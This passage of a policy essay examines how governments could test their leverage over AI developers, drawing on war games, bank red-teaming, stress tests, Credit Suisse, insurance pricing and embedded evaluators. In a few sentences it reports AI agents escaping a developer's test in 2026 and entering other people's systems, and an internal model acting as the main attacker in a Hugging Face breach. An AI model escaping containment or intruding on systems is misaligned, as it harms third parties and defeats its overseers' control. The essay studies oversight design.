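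Restarting the game was reasonable, but the controllers' later decisions are harder to defend. On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders directly to Red's forces, bypassing Van Riper. Controllers had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and strike them. On 5 August they had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands, because Blue was not strong enough to take all four. Blue also could not find Red's commander, so the controllers scripted the character's location every day until Blue killed him on schedule. Van Riper wrote that from 29 July Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy who "could win".

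Van Riper was a proud man and a party to this dispute, but the report quotes the controllers' own messages and includes his grades for how much each restriction distorted the results. He graded several as minor, including news coverage biased towards Blue, which makes his harsher grades easier to believe.

A regulator could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the umpire in the withdrawal exercise suspends the order after an hour, most of the players have nothing left to do. The organisers should record that the order failed after an hour, then continue as if the court had refused to suspend it. They should keep the two results separate so that nobody later reports that the order survived. It would also help if someone other than the order's drafters controlled the rules, whereas Joint Forces Command was testing its own concept.

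### Controlled attacks on banks

Financial regulators have made red-teaming routine. Since 2014 British regulators have used a scheme named CBEST, in which hired attackers try to break into a bank's live systems. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out the steps:

1. The regulator asks a bank to take the test. The bank appoints a small control group, whose members are the only staff who know about it.
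2. An accredited company studies who might attack the bank and how, and writes scenarios.
3. A team of accredited testers carries out the scenarios over about 14 weeks. The control group can halt the test at any time if it threatens to do damage.
4. The bank writes a plan to fix what the testers found, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

A full CBEST assessment usually takes 9 to 12 months. In 13 tests covered by the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, attackers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. Many weaknesses were mundane. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks did not check who was calling. The same firms had rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. Those ratings covered a different subject from the attacks, but a regulator relying on them would have had little warning of these weaknesses.

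The European Central Bank (ECB) introduced a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and authorities could choose whether to use it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by authorities to undergo such a test at least every three years. The ECB oversees the tests of the largest banks and has adopted TIBER-EU for them, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2025). Rules from the European Commission (2025) require at least 12 weeks of active attack, and the authority must approve the test plan first. The practice is also spreading beyond finance. *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre launched a scheme for simulating attackers.

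These tests are good evidence that an opponent finds weaknesses an organisation has missed, and that a regulator can make the organisation fix them. They are weaker evidence about leverage, because they test a bank's defences, not the regulator's orders. To test its orders, the regulator would have to be the target and let another body supervise the repairs. A national audit office could supervise them, since it already examines other agencies and reports to the legislature. Officials found the gap through their own exercises before the run on Northern Rock, but no outside body made them close it in time.

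### A proposal for trials in AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes an early-warning system for the models that developers use internally. People who discover a dangerous ability or a security breach would report it to a government clearinghouse. Officials there would judge how serious it was and pass it to a group of specialists with a plan already written. Mehta would test the system with red-team and blue-team exercises. The invented crises include an insider trying to steal from a developer and an attack on the software used in training. The exercises would measure four things:

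- how long the clearinghouse takes to assess a report and decide who should handle it
- how many of the recommended fixes the developer adopts
- how long an intruder remains in the system
- how good the information is that people disclose

Mehta would also compare these results with how people respond now, without the system. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether a blue team that takes six hours to assess a report is doing well. Nobody has yet run the trials.

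The paper also uses red-teaming in the other sense, where experts attack a model to find its flaws. One of its safety measures adds up the hours experts spend doing this, weighted by how independent they are and how much of the model they can see. Under its illustrative weights, 100 hours by a fully independent expert count as 100 if the expert can examine the model's internals, but as 20 if the expert can only send it prompts. A developer could score well on this measure and still ignore every warning from the clearinghouse.

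The proposed exercises would not reliably detect this problem either. Their red team plays thieves and hackers, and Mehta leaves the case of developers who refuse to comply to later work. The pilot would be voluntary, because neither of the two Commerce Department bodies that might run it can compel reports of AI incidents. The share of fixes adopted comes closest to measuring leverage, but in a voluntary pilot it would mostly reflect the participants' willingness to adopt them. An organiser could add a round in which the red team plays a developer that rejects the most expensive fix, and the blue team has to find a power that would get the developer to adopt it.

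### Britain's red-teamed assessment

Mengesha and colleagues write that Britain's National Capabilities Assessment of 2026 "was red-teamed for the first time". This is slightly stronger than what the government announced. The Cabinet Office reported in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that the government had for the first time "established a dedicated function" to red-team the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science. Earlier assessments may have had critics but no dedicated team.

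In the assessment, the government judges its readiness for the worst plausible emergencies. Officials held sessions on all 23 of its response capabilities and are now dealing with "systemic findings". The Cabinet Office does not describe these findings or explain what the red team did. The team may have played an opponent, or it may only have questioned departments about their answers, which would be a useful but less demanding test. The published account mentions no test of the government's powers over AI developers.

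It is too early to say whether the red-teaming made Britain better prepared. Later in 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* called the country underprepared and its resilience plans largely out of date, because they deal with one emergency at a time. But it assessed the country as a whole, and departments had had only a few months to act on the red-teaming findings.

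### Secrecy, capture and harm

An effective red team produces a list of ways to beat the government, so officials have good reason to keep the list secret. But secrecy also lets an agency hide an embarrassing result. Van Riper's report stayed classified for more than 20 years, although journalists had learned of the dispute within weeks. The Bank of England has found a sensible compromise: it publishes common weaknesses every year without naming the banks. A regulator could similarly publish how many orders it tested and how many serious faults it had repaired, and show the details privately to auditors and a few legislators.

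The people who set an exercise's rules can also bend them in their own favour. An agency that wants a bigger budget may prefer to lose, while one that wants to look competent may choose a weak red team. People who have worked for developers are the best choice to play a developer's lawyer, but some of them will hope to work for developers again. Mehta's proposal addresses a similar conflict with two rules that would also suit a red team. Developers' staff would have to stand aside when their own company is involved, and officials would have to wait before taking jobs in the industry.

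Mehta also warns of the opposite danger, that the government could misuse what it learns to coerce companies or punish those out of political favour. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, developers may well refuse to help with exercises unless the law limits how the government can use the results.

Live tests can harm people who never agreed to take part, as when AI agents escaped in the summer of 2026 and entered other people's systems. Serving a real withdrawal order as a drill would be reckless, because hospitals and businesses would lose a tool they rely on. Officials can rehearse most of the steps without that risk. They can time how long it takes to get an order signed and delivered to the right person at the company, then stop before the order takes effect.

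Regulators could also ask to observe a withdrawal that is already planned, since developers regularly retire old models. They would follow one retirement from start to finish, recording how long each group of customers took to switch and which ones asked for more time. Because the developer would be cooperating, this would not show how hard it would fight a withdrawal order, but it would give regulators a realistic deadline to include in one.

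## Stress tests and ratings of government capability

A regulator can learn how customers cope with months of notice by watching a developer retire an old model. To learn how they would cope if a model were withdrawn overnight, it could use a stress test, which is a calculation or trial of how an institution would fare under a specified severe shock. Banks have taken such tests for years, and the best-known one took place during a crisis.

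### The American bank tests of 2009

In early 2009 nobody knew how much more the largest American banks would lose on mortgages and other loans, and the doubt itself was making it harder for them to lend. Supervisors decided to estimate losses simultaneously at all 19 banking groups with more than $100 billion of assets, which together held two-thirds of the American banking system's assets.

The supervisors used two scenarios, which they published in the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The baseline followed the average of professional forecasts, and the "more adverse" scenario described a deeper and longer recession.

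| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP | −2.0% | +2.1% | −3.3% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The Fed wanted conditions that were severe but plausible. Judging by past forecasting errors, it put the chance of unemployment averaging 10.3 per cent or more in 2010 at roughly one in ten. (In 2009 unemployment actually averaged 9.3 per cent, which was worse than the adverse scenario, but in 2010 it was milder.)

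1. The Fed gave the banks a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan. In the adverse scenario, for example, they could expect to lose 18 to 20 per cent of their credit card lending over two years. A bank could use a different rate if it had evidence.
2. Each bank estimated its losses and income to the end of 2010.
3. More than 150 supervisors, analysts and economists compared the banks' estimates with each other and with their own calculations.
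4. They worked out how much capital each bank would have left, and how much it needed to add.

The main requirement concerned common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. At the end of 2010 it had to be at least 4 per cent of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Take an invented bank with $100 billion of these risk-weighted assets and $5 billion of common equity. In the adverse scenario it loses $8 billion, but it has $5 billion of income and reserves to set against this. Ignoring taxes and dividends,

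equity left = $5 billion − $8 billion + $5 billion = $2 billion

equity needed = 4% × $100 billion = $4 billion.

The bank must raise $2 billion.

The Federal Reserve announced the real results on 7 May. In the adverse scenario, the 19 groups would lose about $600 billion, including a larger share of their loans than American banks had lost in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of them were short of capital, by $185 billion in total. Some had already sold assets or improved their finances since December, which left $75 billion to raise. The ten had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. Nine raised the money in time, and the Treasury put more money into the tenth, the car lender GMAC.

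Supervisors normally keep the results of bank examinations secret. They published these results because they thought it would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. An investor who suspects that any of 19 banks could be hiding a huge loss may avoid all of them. Once the investor knows each bank's shortfall, it becomes reasonable to lend to the sound ones again. Supervisors had released their method two weeks before the results, so outsiders could judge how tough the test was.

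Publishing the results was safer because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. Without that promise, naming a bank with a large shortfall might have started a run on it. An AI regulator that published a similar list, perhaps of hospitals that could not function without a particular model, would also need help ready for them.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the wrong direction for rates

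In 2010 Congress required large banks to undergo regular stress tests. The tests did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups and their investors. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent, for example, loses about a fifth of its value if new bonds pay 4 per cent. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion and were ready to withdraw another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

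Bloomberg (2023) reported that the Fed's stress-test scenarios had almost always combined a recession with sharply falling short-term rates, with exceptions in 2013 and 2015. Such a recession was a reasonable fear after 2008, but falling rates tend to raise the value of a bank's bonds. The standard scenario would probably have made Silicon Valley Bank's bonds look like a strength.

Silicon Valley Bank never took the Fed's test. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which the strictest rules applied, and the Fed relaxed its own rules the following year. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank's first supervisory test would have come in 2024. Under the old rules it would have been tested in 2020 and then every year. But those tests would have used the same falling interest rates, so restoring the old timetable would not have been enough. The old rules also required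 banks to run their own tests, with scenarios based on their particular weaknesses. Those tests would have had a better chance of catching the problem, although the bank would have written the scenarios itself.

The economist Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that nobody needed a stress test, because the bank's routine reports already showed that it was probably insolvent at market prices. At the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds that it planned to keep until they matured, which was more than its $13.7 billion of common equity. The bank also held too little cash and too few easily sold assets to pass its own liquidity tests. A better stress-test scenario would have helped mainly by making supervisors look at numbers they already had, and they would still have needed to act on them.

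Supervisors were slow to change their scenarios. Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* reports that interest rates still fell in the scenario for the 2023 test, whose results came out more than three months after the failure. The Fed added an exploratory scenario with rising rates in 2024.

### Credit Suisse and the plan nobody used

A week after Silicon Valley Bank closed, Switzerland had to decide what to do about Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank. Swiss officials were much better prepared. Only months earlier, the regulator, FINMA, had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

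Under the resolution plan, FINMA would have wiped out Credit Suisse's shareholders and turned more than 50 billion Swiss francs of its bonds into new shares, a step called a bail-in. FINMA had spent months preparing the plan with American and British authorities. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) confirms that it was ready on Sunday 19 March. The bank would have reopened on Monday with common equity worth about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, several times what a large bank normally holds.

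Instead, the government arranged for UBS, the bank's rival, to buy it for 3 billion francs. The government used emergency powers to bypass a vote by either bank's shareholders, and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses. The central bank offered huge loans.

- **Confidence.** Credit Suisse met its capital requirements on 15 March, but customers were leaving because they no longer trusted it. Officials doubted that extra capital would bring them back, while a takeover by UBS offered immediate certainty.
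- **Contagion.** The American failures had already frightened investors, and imposing losses on bondholders might have spread the panic.
- **American law.** Many of the bondholders were American, and US law would have treated the conversion of their bonds as a sale of shares. The sale needed an exemption, which the American securities regulator does not confirm in advance.
- **Going first.** Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter did not want Switzerland to be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank, as BusinessLIVE (2023) reported.

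Switzerland also had no permanent public facility for lending to a bank in resolution. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had recommended one in 2016. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) criticises the Swiss government for its reluctance to create one. But officials had drafted the law by March 2023 and brought it in by decree that weekend, and the loans it allowed would also have been available in a resolution. The lack of a permanent facility made the weekend harder but probably did not determine the outcome.

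There was a separate emergency plan that would have protected the bank's essential Swiss business. According to Homburger's *Deep Dive Parent Bank Resolution Planning* (2025), using it would probably have bankrupted the parent company, so it was no use to a government that wanted to save the whole group.

It is still unclear whether the fear of contagion was justified, because no country has yet resolved a bank of this kind through a bail-in. Thirteen large investors told the Financial Stability Board that the market had mostly expected a bail-in. The Board considers the effect of a bail-in on markets hard to judge in hindsight. It still defends the international rules behind the plan, but it has an interest in doing so because it wrote them. The Swiss government considers that the parliamentary inquiry confirmed its choice.

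The plan may have been useful even though nobody carried it out. If the merger talks had failed, FINMA would have used it that Sunday, and shareholders would have received nothing. That prospect must have made it easier for Credit Suisse to accept a low price. In the terms used for AI developers, bail-in was a lever that probably gave officials some influence over the bank even though they had only rehearsed it.

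FINMA's preparations had shown whether officials could carry out the plan, but not whether a minister would choose it. Keller-Sutter had run the finance ministry for less than three months. An AI regulator that has a shutdown order ready should also ask the minister who would sign it what might lead them to refuse. If the minister is afraid to be the first to use the power, the regulator could look for a smaller case in which to use it beforehand.

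### What a stress test would measure in AI

For the 2009 stress tests, bank supervisors had a recession to simulate, a number to measure and a pass mark. A stress test in AI also needs a scenario, a measure and a pass mark, but someone must first decide whom to test.

| Whose ability | Possible shock | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's, to carry out a shutdown order | The government orders it to withdraw one model from one group of users | Hours until the whole group loses access, and how many other people lose it too |
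| Customers', to lose a model overnight | The model stops at midnight and does not come back | Days until normal work resumes |
| The government's, to act | A credible report of a dangerous model arrives on a Friday evening | Hours until a lawful order reaches the right person at the developer |

The export letter of June 2026 was an unplanned test of whether Anthropic could distinguish foreign users from Americans, and Americans lost access along with the foreign users. In a planned test, Anthropic would only have had to show how it would distinguish them.

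Testing customers may be more useful for leverage, because the harm they would suffer is a large part of what makes a government hesitate. Suppose a bank uses a model to check 50,000 payments a day for fraud. If the model disappears, its staff can check 20,000 a day. After three days the bank switches to another developer's model, which lets it check 60,000 a day. Then

backlog after three days = 3 × (50,000 − 20,000) = 90,000 payments

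time to clear it = 90,000 ÷ (60,000 − 50,000) = 9 days.

Losing the model therefore disrupts the bank for 12 days, although it has a replacement after three. If 30 banks name the same replacement, its developer may not have enough computing capacity to serve them all at once. A bank testing itself would not see this problem, so a regulator would need to test the banks together, as American supervisors did in 2009. Financial regulators could run such a test without a new AI law, since they already supervise the banks.

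Silicon Valley Bank's case suggests that a regulator could easily test the wrong scenario. If the scenario is a technical fault that the developer repairs in four hours, nearly every customer will pass, but they might still be helpless if a government withdrew the model for good.

Checking the answers would be hard. The American supervisors had decades of data on loan losses and more than 150 people for 19 banks. The European Commission's unit for evaluating AI models has 36 staff, and no regulator has decades of data on withdrawn models. In the first few years, officials would have to rely heavily on the companies' own estimates, or switch off a model on a small scale and time what happened. For example, a hospital could agree to do without its model for one quiet afternoon.

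### Pricing an imagined disaster

Insurers could supply some of the missing numbers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as they already do for terrorism. Daniel Carpenter, who studies regulation at Harvard, had worked out the theory in an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). *Dark Speculation* argues that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones, so someone has to imagine disasters systematically before anyone can estimate their cost.

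After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law that requires certain insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism. The government pays most of the losses above a threshold. The Treasury collects data from these insurers every year. It writes a detailed scenario, and each insurer estimates how much it and the government would each have to pay. A third party combines the answers so that the Treasury does not see any single company's figures. Only small insurers are exempt, and at least 90 per cent of the relevant companies respond.

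In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over a group of data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider for up to 168 hours. The Treasury gives the exact coordinates of the crash so insurers can look up which buildings they cover there. Total losses exceeded $240 billion in an earlier modelled attack on nuclear power plants.

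The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues think the AI version would also discourage exaggeration, because an underwriter has to explain where each dollar of damage comes from.

They acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and could set off others, which would make it much harder to price than a plane crash. They reply that many of the losses would be of familiar kinds, such as those from a long power cut, whatever the cause. They add that terrorism was thought uninsurable in 2001 and now has a healthy insurance market. But the government carries the most extreme terrorism losses, so the comparison shows that insurers can estimate such losses, not that they would cover them alone. Insurers also count only what their policies would pay, so their total would leave out much of the harm, including most deaths and any harm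 to the uninsured.

Even a rough price would help a minister who was deciding whether to withdraw a model. Suppose that withdrawing it would cost the country $2 billion, and that it would certainly prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The order is worth giving if the chance of the disaster is above

$2 billion ÷ $100 billion = 2%.

If the withdrawal had only an even chance of preventing the disaster, the figure would be 4 per cent. The minister would still have to judge the probability, but it is easier to judge whether it is above 2 per cent than whether the model is "too dangerous". The Treasury could get the other number in the same way, by asking insurers what they would pay out if a widely used model became unavailable overnight.

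### Rating what a government can do

British officials rank national risks by likelihood and impact, and leave out those more than two years away or with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Mengesha and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate such chances for advanced AI, so they would avoid probabilities. In their four-step method, a government would instead work out what it would need to do in many different crises, and then prepare whatever it would need most often.

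**Build a library of scenarios.** It covers four classes of threat, and each class has three questions with two possible answers.

| Threat class | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many hold the capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
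| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Do few or many hold the capability? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do few or many hold the capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. For cyberattacks, one combination is an unintended attack by an autonomous AI that few people have. An agent that escapes from its developer's test, as happened in the summer of 2026, would fit it. Eight combinations for each of four classes should produce 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures). The grid is meant to stop planners from simply choosing the scenarios that worry them most. In the 2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government used for national planning involved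 terrorism.

The full list has 65 government capabilities, each combining a function with a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means that the government can cut off access to a model that people are using.

**Rate every capability in every scenario.** Raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates, and give two scores from 1 to 3.

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for the capability?
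- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it?
- Effectiveness (E): 1 means that it makes no noticeable difference, and 3 that it changes the course of the crisis.
- Externalities (X): 1 means that it costs only money and effort, and 3 that it causes lasting harm or hurts people who were in little danger.

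Each rating describes a capability at the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know to use it and could reach the target. Each scenario has a severity (S) from 1 to 3, where 3 is a threat to humanity's existence.

Ranking capabilities requires choosing a decision rule, which sets the conditions under which a capability counts as useful in a scenario. Capabilities that count as useful in more scenarios rank higher.

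| Rule | A capability counts if | Suits a government that wants |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Help in many futures without serious side effects |
| Decisive only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Only what changes the outcome |
| Do no harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | No harm to third parties |
| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | No single gap that ruins the response |
| Worst case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | Insurance against extinction |

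### The no-regret rule on three invented scenarios

For a capability *c*, the no-regret rule counts the scenarios *s* that meet its three conditions:

no-regret score of *c* = |{*s* : A = yes and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|.

The vertical bars mean "the number of". This example uses invented scenarios and ratings for two capabilities, which are cutting off access to a model and having a lead agency that can bring the rest of the government together.

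| Scenario | Cutting off access | Counts? | Lead agency | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a company's online model to attack banks | A = yes, E = 3, X = 2 | Yes | A = yes, E = 2, X = 1 | Yes |
| Someone uses a downloaded open-weight model to design a virus | A = yes, E = 1, X = 1 | No | A = yes, E = 2, X = 1 | Yes |
| A model that schedules ambulances nationwide starts to make errors in one city | A = yes, E = 3, X = 3 | No | A = yes, E = 2, X = 1 | Yes |
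| Score | | 1 of 3 | | 3 of 3 |

Cutting off access fails in the second scenario because copies of the model are already everywhere. It would work in the third but endanger patients in cities where the model was working properly. The lead agency is easily the best option, although it does not solve any of the three crises by itself.

The order reverses under the "decisive only" rule, because cutting off access still counts in the first scenario, while the lead agency never reaches E = 3 and scores nothing. A government that used only the no-regret rule could coordinate well but have no way to stop a model.

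### The pilot

The team tried the method in the summer of 2026, but had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It did the ratings itself, without a panel of outside experts. It presents the results as an illustration and does not commit to the specific ranking.

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, led the list under nearly every rule. The team suggests that a government could therefore start preparing before it has decided how much risk to accept, for example by choosing a lead agency for each type of crisis. That is good advice, but the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five require only E ≥ 2 and so were likely to produce similar lists. Under the "decisive only" rule, which requires E = 3, mobilising institutions counted in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing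 a model's deployment came top with 32 per cent.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of being able to use each one, and the chances were independent, it would have all 12 only

0.9¹² = 28%

of the time. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with some of the capabilities may effectively have none. This is probably too gloomy, since a partial response could still limit the damage, and raters who imagine a catastrophe may be quick to call everything necessary. But it is a good reason to test the capabilities together.

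The pilot also gives a rough idea of what governments could improvise. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62 per cent of the ratings were for a capability that the government would need but could not put together in time. For cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do more of the work, the figure was 36 per cent.

The existential scenarios called for four capabilities that the less extreme scenarios did not require. All four were forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, model deployment and infrastructure. This finding is the most relevant to leverage over developers, because a government would usually need power over a developer or its suppliers to use these capabilities. Officials would also find them hard to justify in an ordinary budget, because they are needed only in existential scenarios.

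The method's ratings assume a generically competent state, so they do not show whether a particular government has these capabilities. "Contain × deployment" could score well in a country with no law that allows it. Officials would have to compare the results with a list of their legal powers and a map of suppliers. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which had a red team in 2026, would be a natural place to do this.

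A full rating would take a lot of work, but a government could manage it. With 28 scenarios, experts would have to rate 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations. At ten minutes each, one expert would need about 300 hours, or eight working weeks, and a panel of ten would need 80 working weeks in total. The panel would have to repeat some of the ratings as the technology changed. The American planning scenarios still shaped the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

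## The argument that only a confrontation reveals leverage

Governments that use lists of powers, supply-chain maps, exercises and stress tests assume they can learn about their leverage before they need it. A sceptic could reply that these methods miss what decides a real dispute, such as facts the developer hides and how much harm each side will tolerate. The sceptic would conclude that officials should save their money and learn during the dispute. Some of the sceptic's premises are much stronger than others.

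### Facts the developer keeps private

The effect of an order depends on how the developer's software sorts its users, what its contracts allow and which customers have a second supplier. Outsiders can see little of this. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. In June 2026, the Commerce Department seems to have learned only by sending its letter that Anthropic had no quick way to exclude foreigners.

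Inspectors can uncover such facts before a confrontation. In October 2026 Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, on terms described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require cuts in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

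METR had already found a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, but it thought the true figure might be higher. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any developer whose research had doubled in speed because of AI. An official with only the public report would have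 concluded that the law did not yet apply to Anthropic, while an inspector who had seen the private version would have had reason to ask whether it did.

The public learned much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Cotra (2026) had explained about six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that readers need the evidence to tell whether an evaluator judged the risk of losing control of AI well, because nobody has a settled method for measuring it. Cotra works at METR and so was asking for scrutiny of METR's own work. A regulator could avoid the problem by reading the full report in confidence.

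OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo gives its conditions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

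| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk team can see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety evaluations |
| Main limits on publishing | Cuts in categories set in advance | Cuts, and nothing employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Cuts, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

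The last restriction is serious because the main attacker in the Hugging Face breach was an internal model. Transluce may see such a model but cannot publish its findings about it. The full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

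Conversations with employees are also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. A safety researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

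Transluce will at least report what further access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Regulators should read that part closely, because any refusals would show them where to look once they have legal powers.

All this access depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers flatly that it is not. METR has about 35 employees and no legal authority. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

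Gyges's September verdict looks too harsh after METR's November reports, which were probably unwelcome to Anthropic. But a developer would be most tempted to withdraw access during a confrontation, so a government that wants to rely on inspection needs a right to inspect. The European Commission has had that right since August 2026.

The evaluators look for dangerous behaviour in models, which is only part of what a regulator needs to know. Someone looking for leverage would ask how long it takes to remove a model from one group of customers, or which supplier's failure would delay the next model. An engineer or a contracts manager could probably answer either question in an afternoon.

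### How much cost each side will bear

An inspector can't look up how long a chief executive would hold out. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why this is hard to learn. War is expensive, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each side knows its own strength and determination better than its opponent does, and can get a better deal by exaggerating them.

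The same reasoning applies to a dispute over a model. Suppose a government wants a developer to pause a model for 100 days and the developer wants no pause. If they go to court, the government has a 60 per cent chance of getting all 100 days and otherwise gets nothing, so it can expect 60 days on average. The case would cost the government as much as losing 10 days of the pause, and the developer as much as 20 extra days of it. Then

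shortest pause the government would accept = 60 − 10 = 50 days

longest pause the developer would accept = 60 + 20 = 80 days.

Both would prefer any pause between 50 and 80 days to a court case.

Now suppose the government doesn't know the developer's costs. The developer may be vulnerable, with the costs above, or tough, with costs worth only 5 days. A tough developer would accept a pause of at most 65 days. A vulnerable developer will also claim to be tough to get the shorter pause, so the government can't tell from the claim which type it faces.

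If the government asks for 65 days, either kind of developer agrees. If it asks for 80, a vulnerable developer agrees but a tough one goes to court, which is worth only 50 days to the government after its costs. A government that sees a 70 per cent chance that the developer is vulnerable would calculate

average result of asking for 80 days = 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 days.

That is better than 65, so it asks for 80 and accepts a 30 per cent chance of a court case. If the case happens, both sides would have been better off agreeing on 60 days. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic looks like this kind of bet.

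An exercise can't reveal which kind of developer the government faces, but it can change the odds. Suppose that a stress test shows that most customers would wait for the model to return, and officials lower their estimate from 70 per cent to 40. Asking for 80 days is now worth

0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62 days,

so they ask for 65 and nobody goes to court. They are still unsure about the developer, and if it is in fact vulnerable they have given up 15 days. The evidence only had to move their estimate below 50 per cent, where the two demands are worth the same. Had it moved the estimate from 70 to 60, they would have made the same demand as before.

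Officials can also learn from behaviour that would be hard or risky to fake. In its talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. A company that was posturing might have defended all of them, or none. This was probably better evidence of Anthropic's determination than any public statement, and the Pentagon had it before Hegseth set his deadline. Stating its cash reserves in a prospectus would be another example, because a company can face legal penalties for misstating them.

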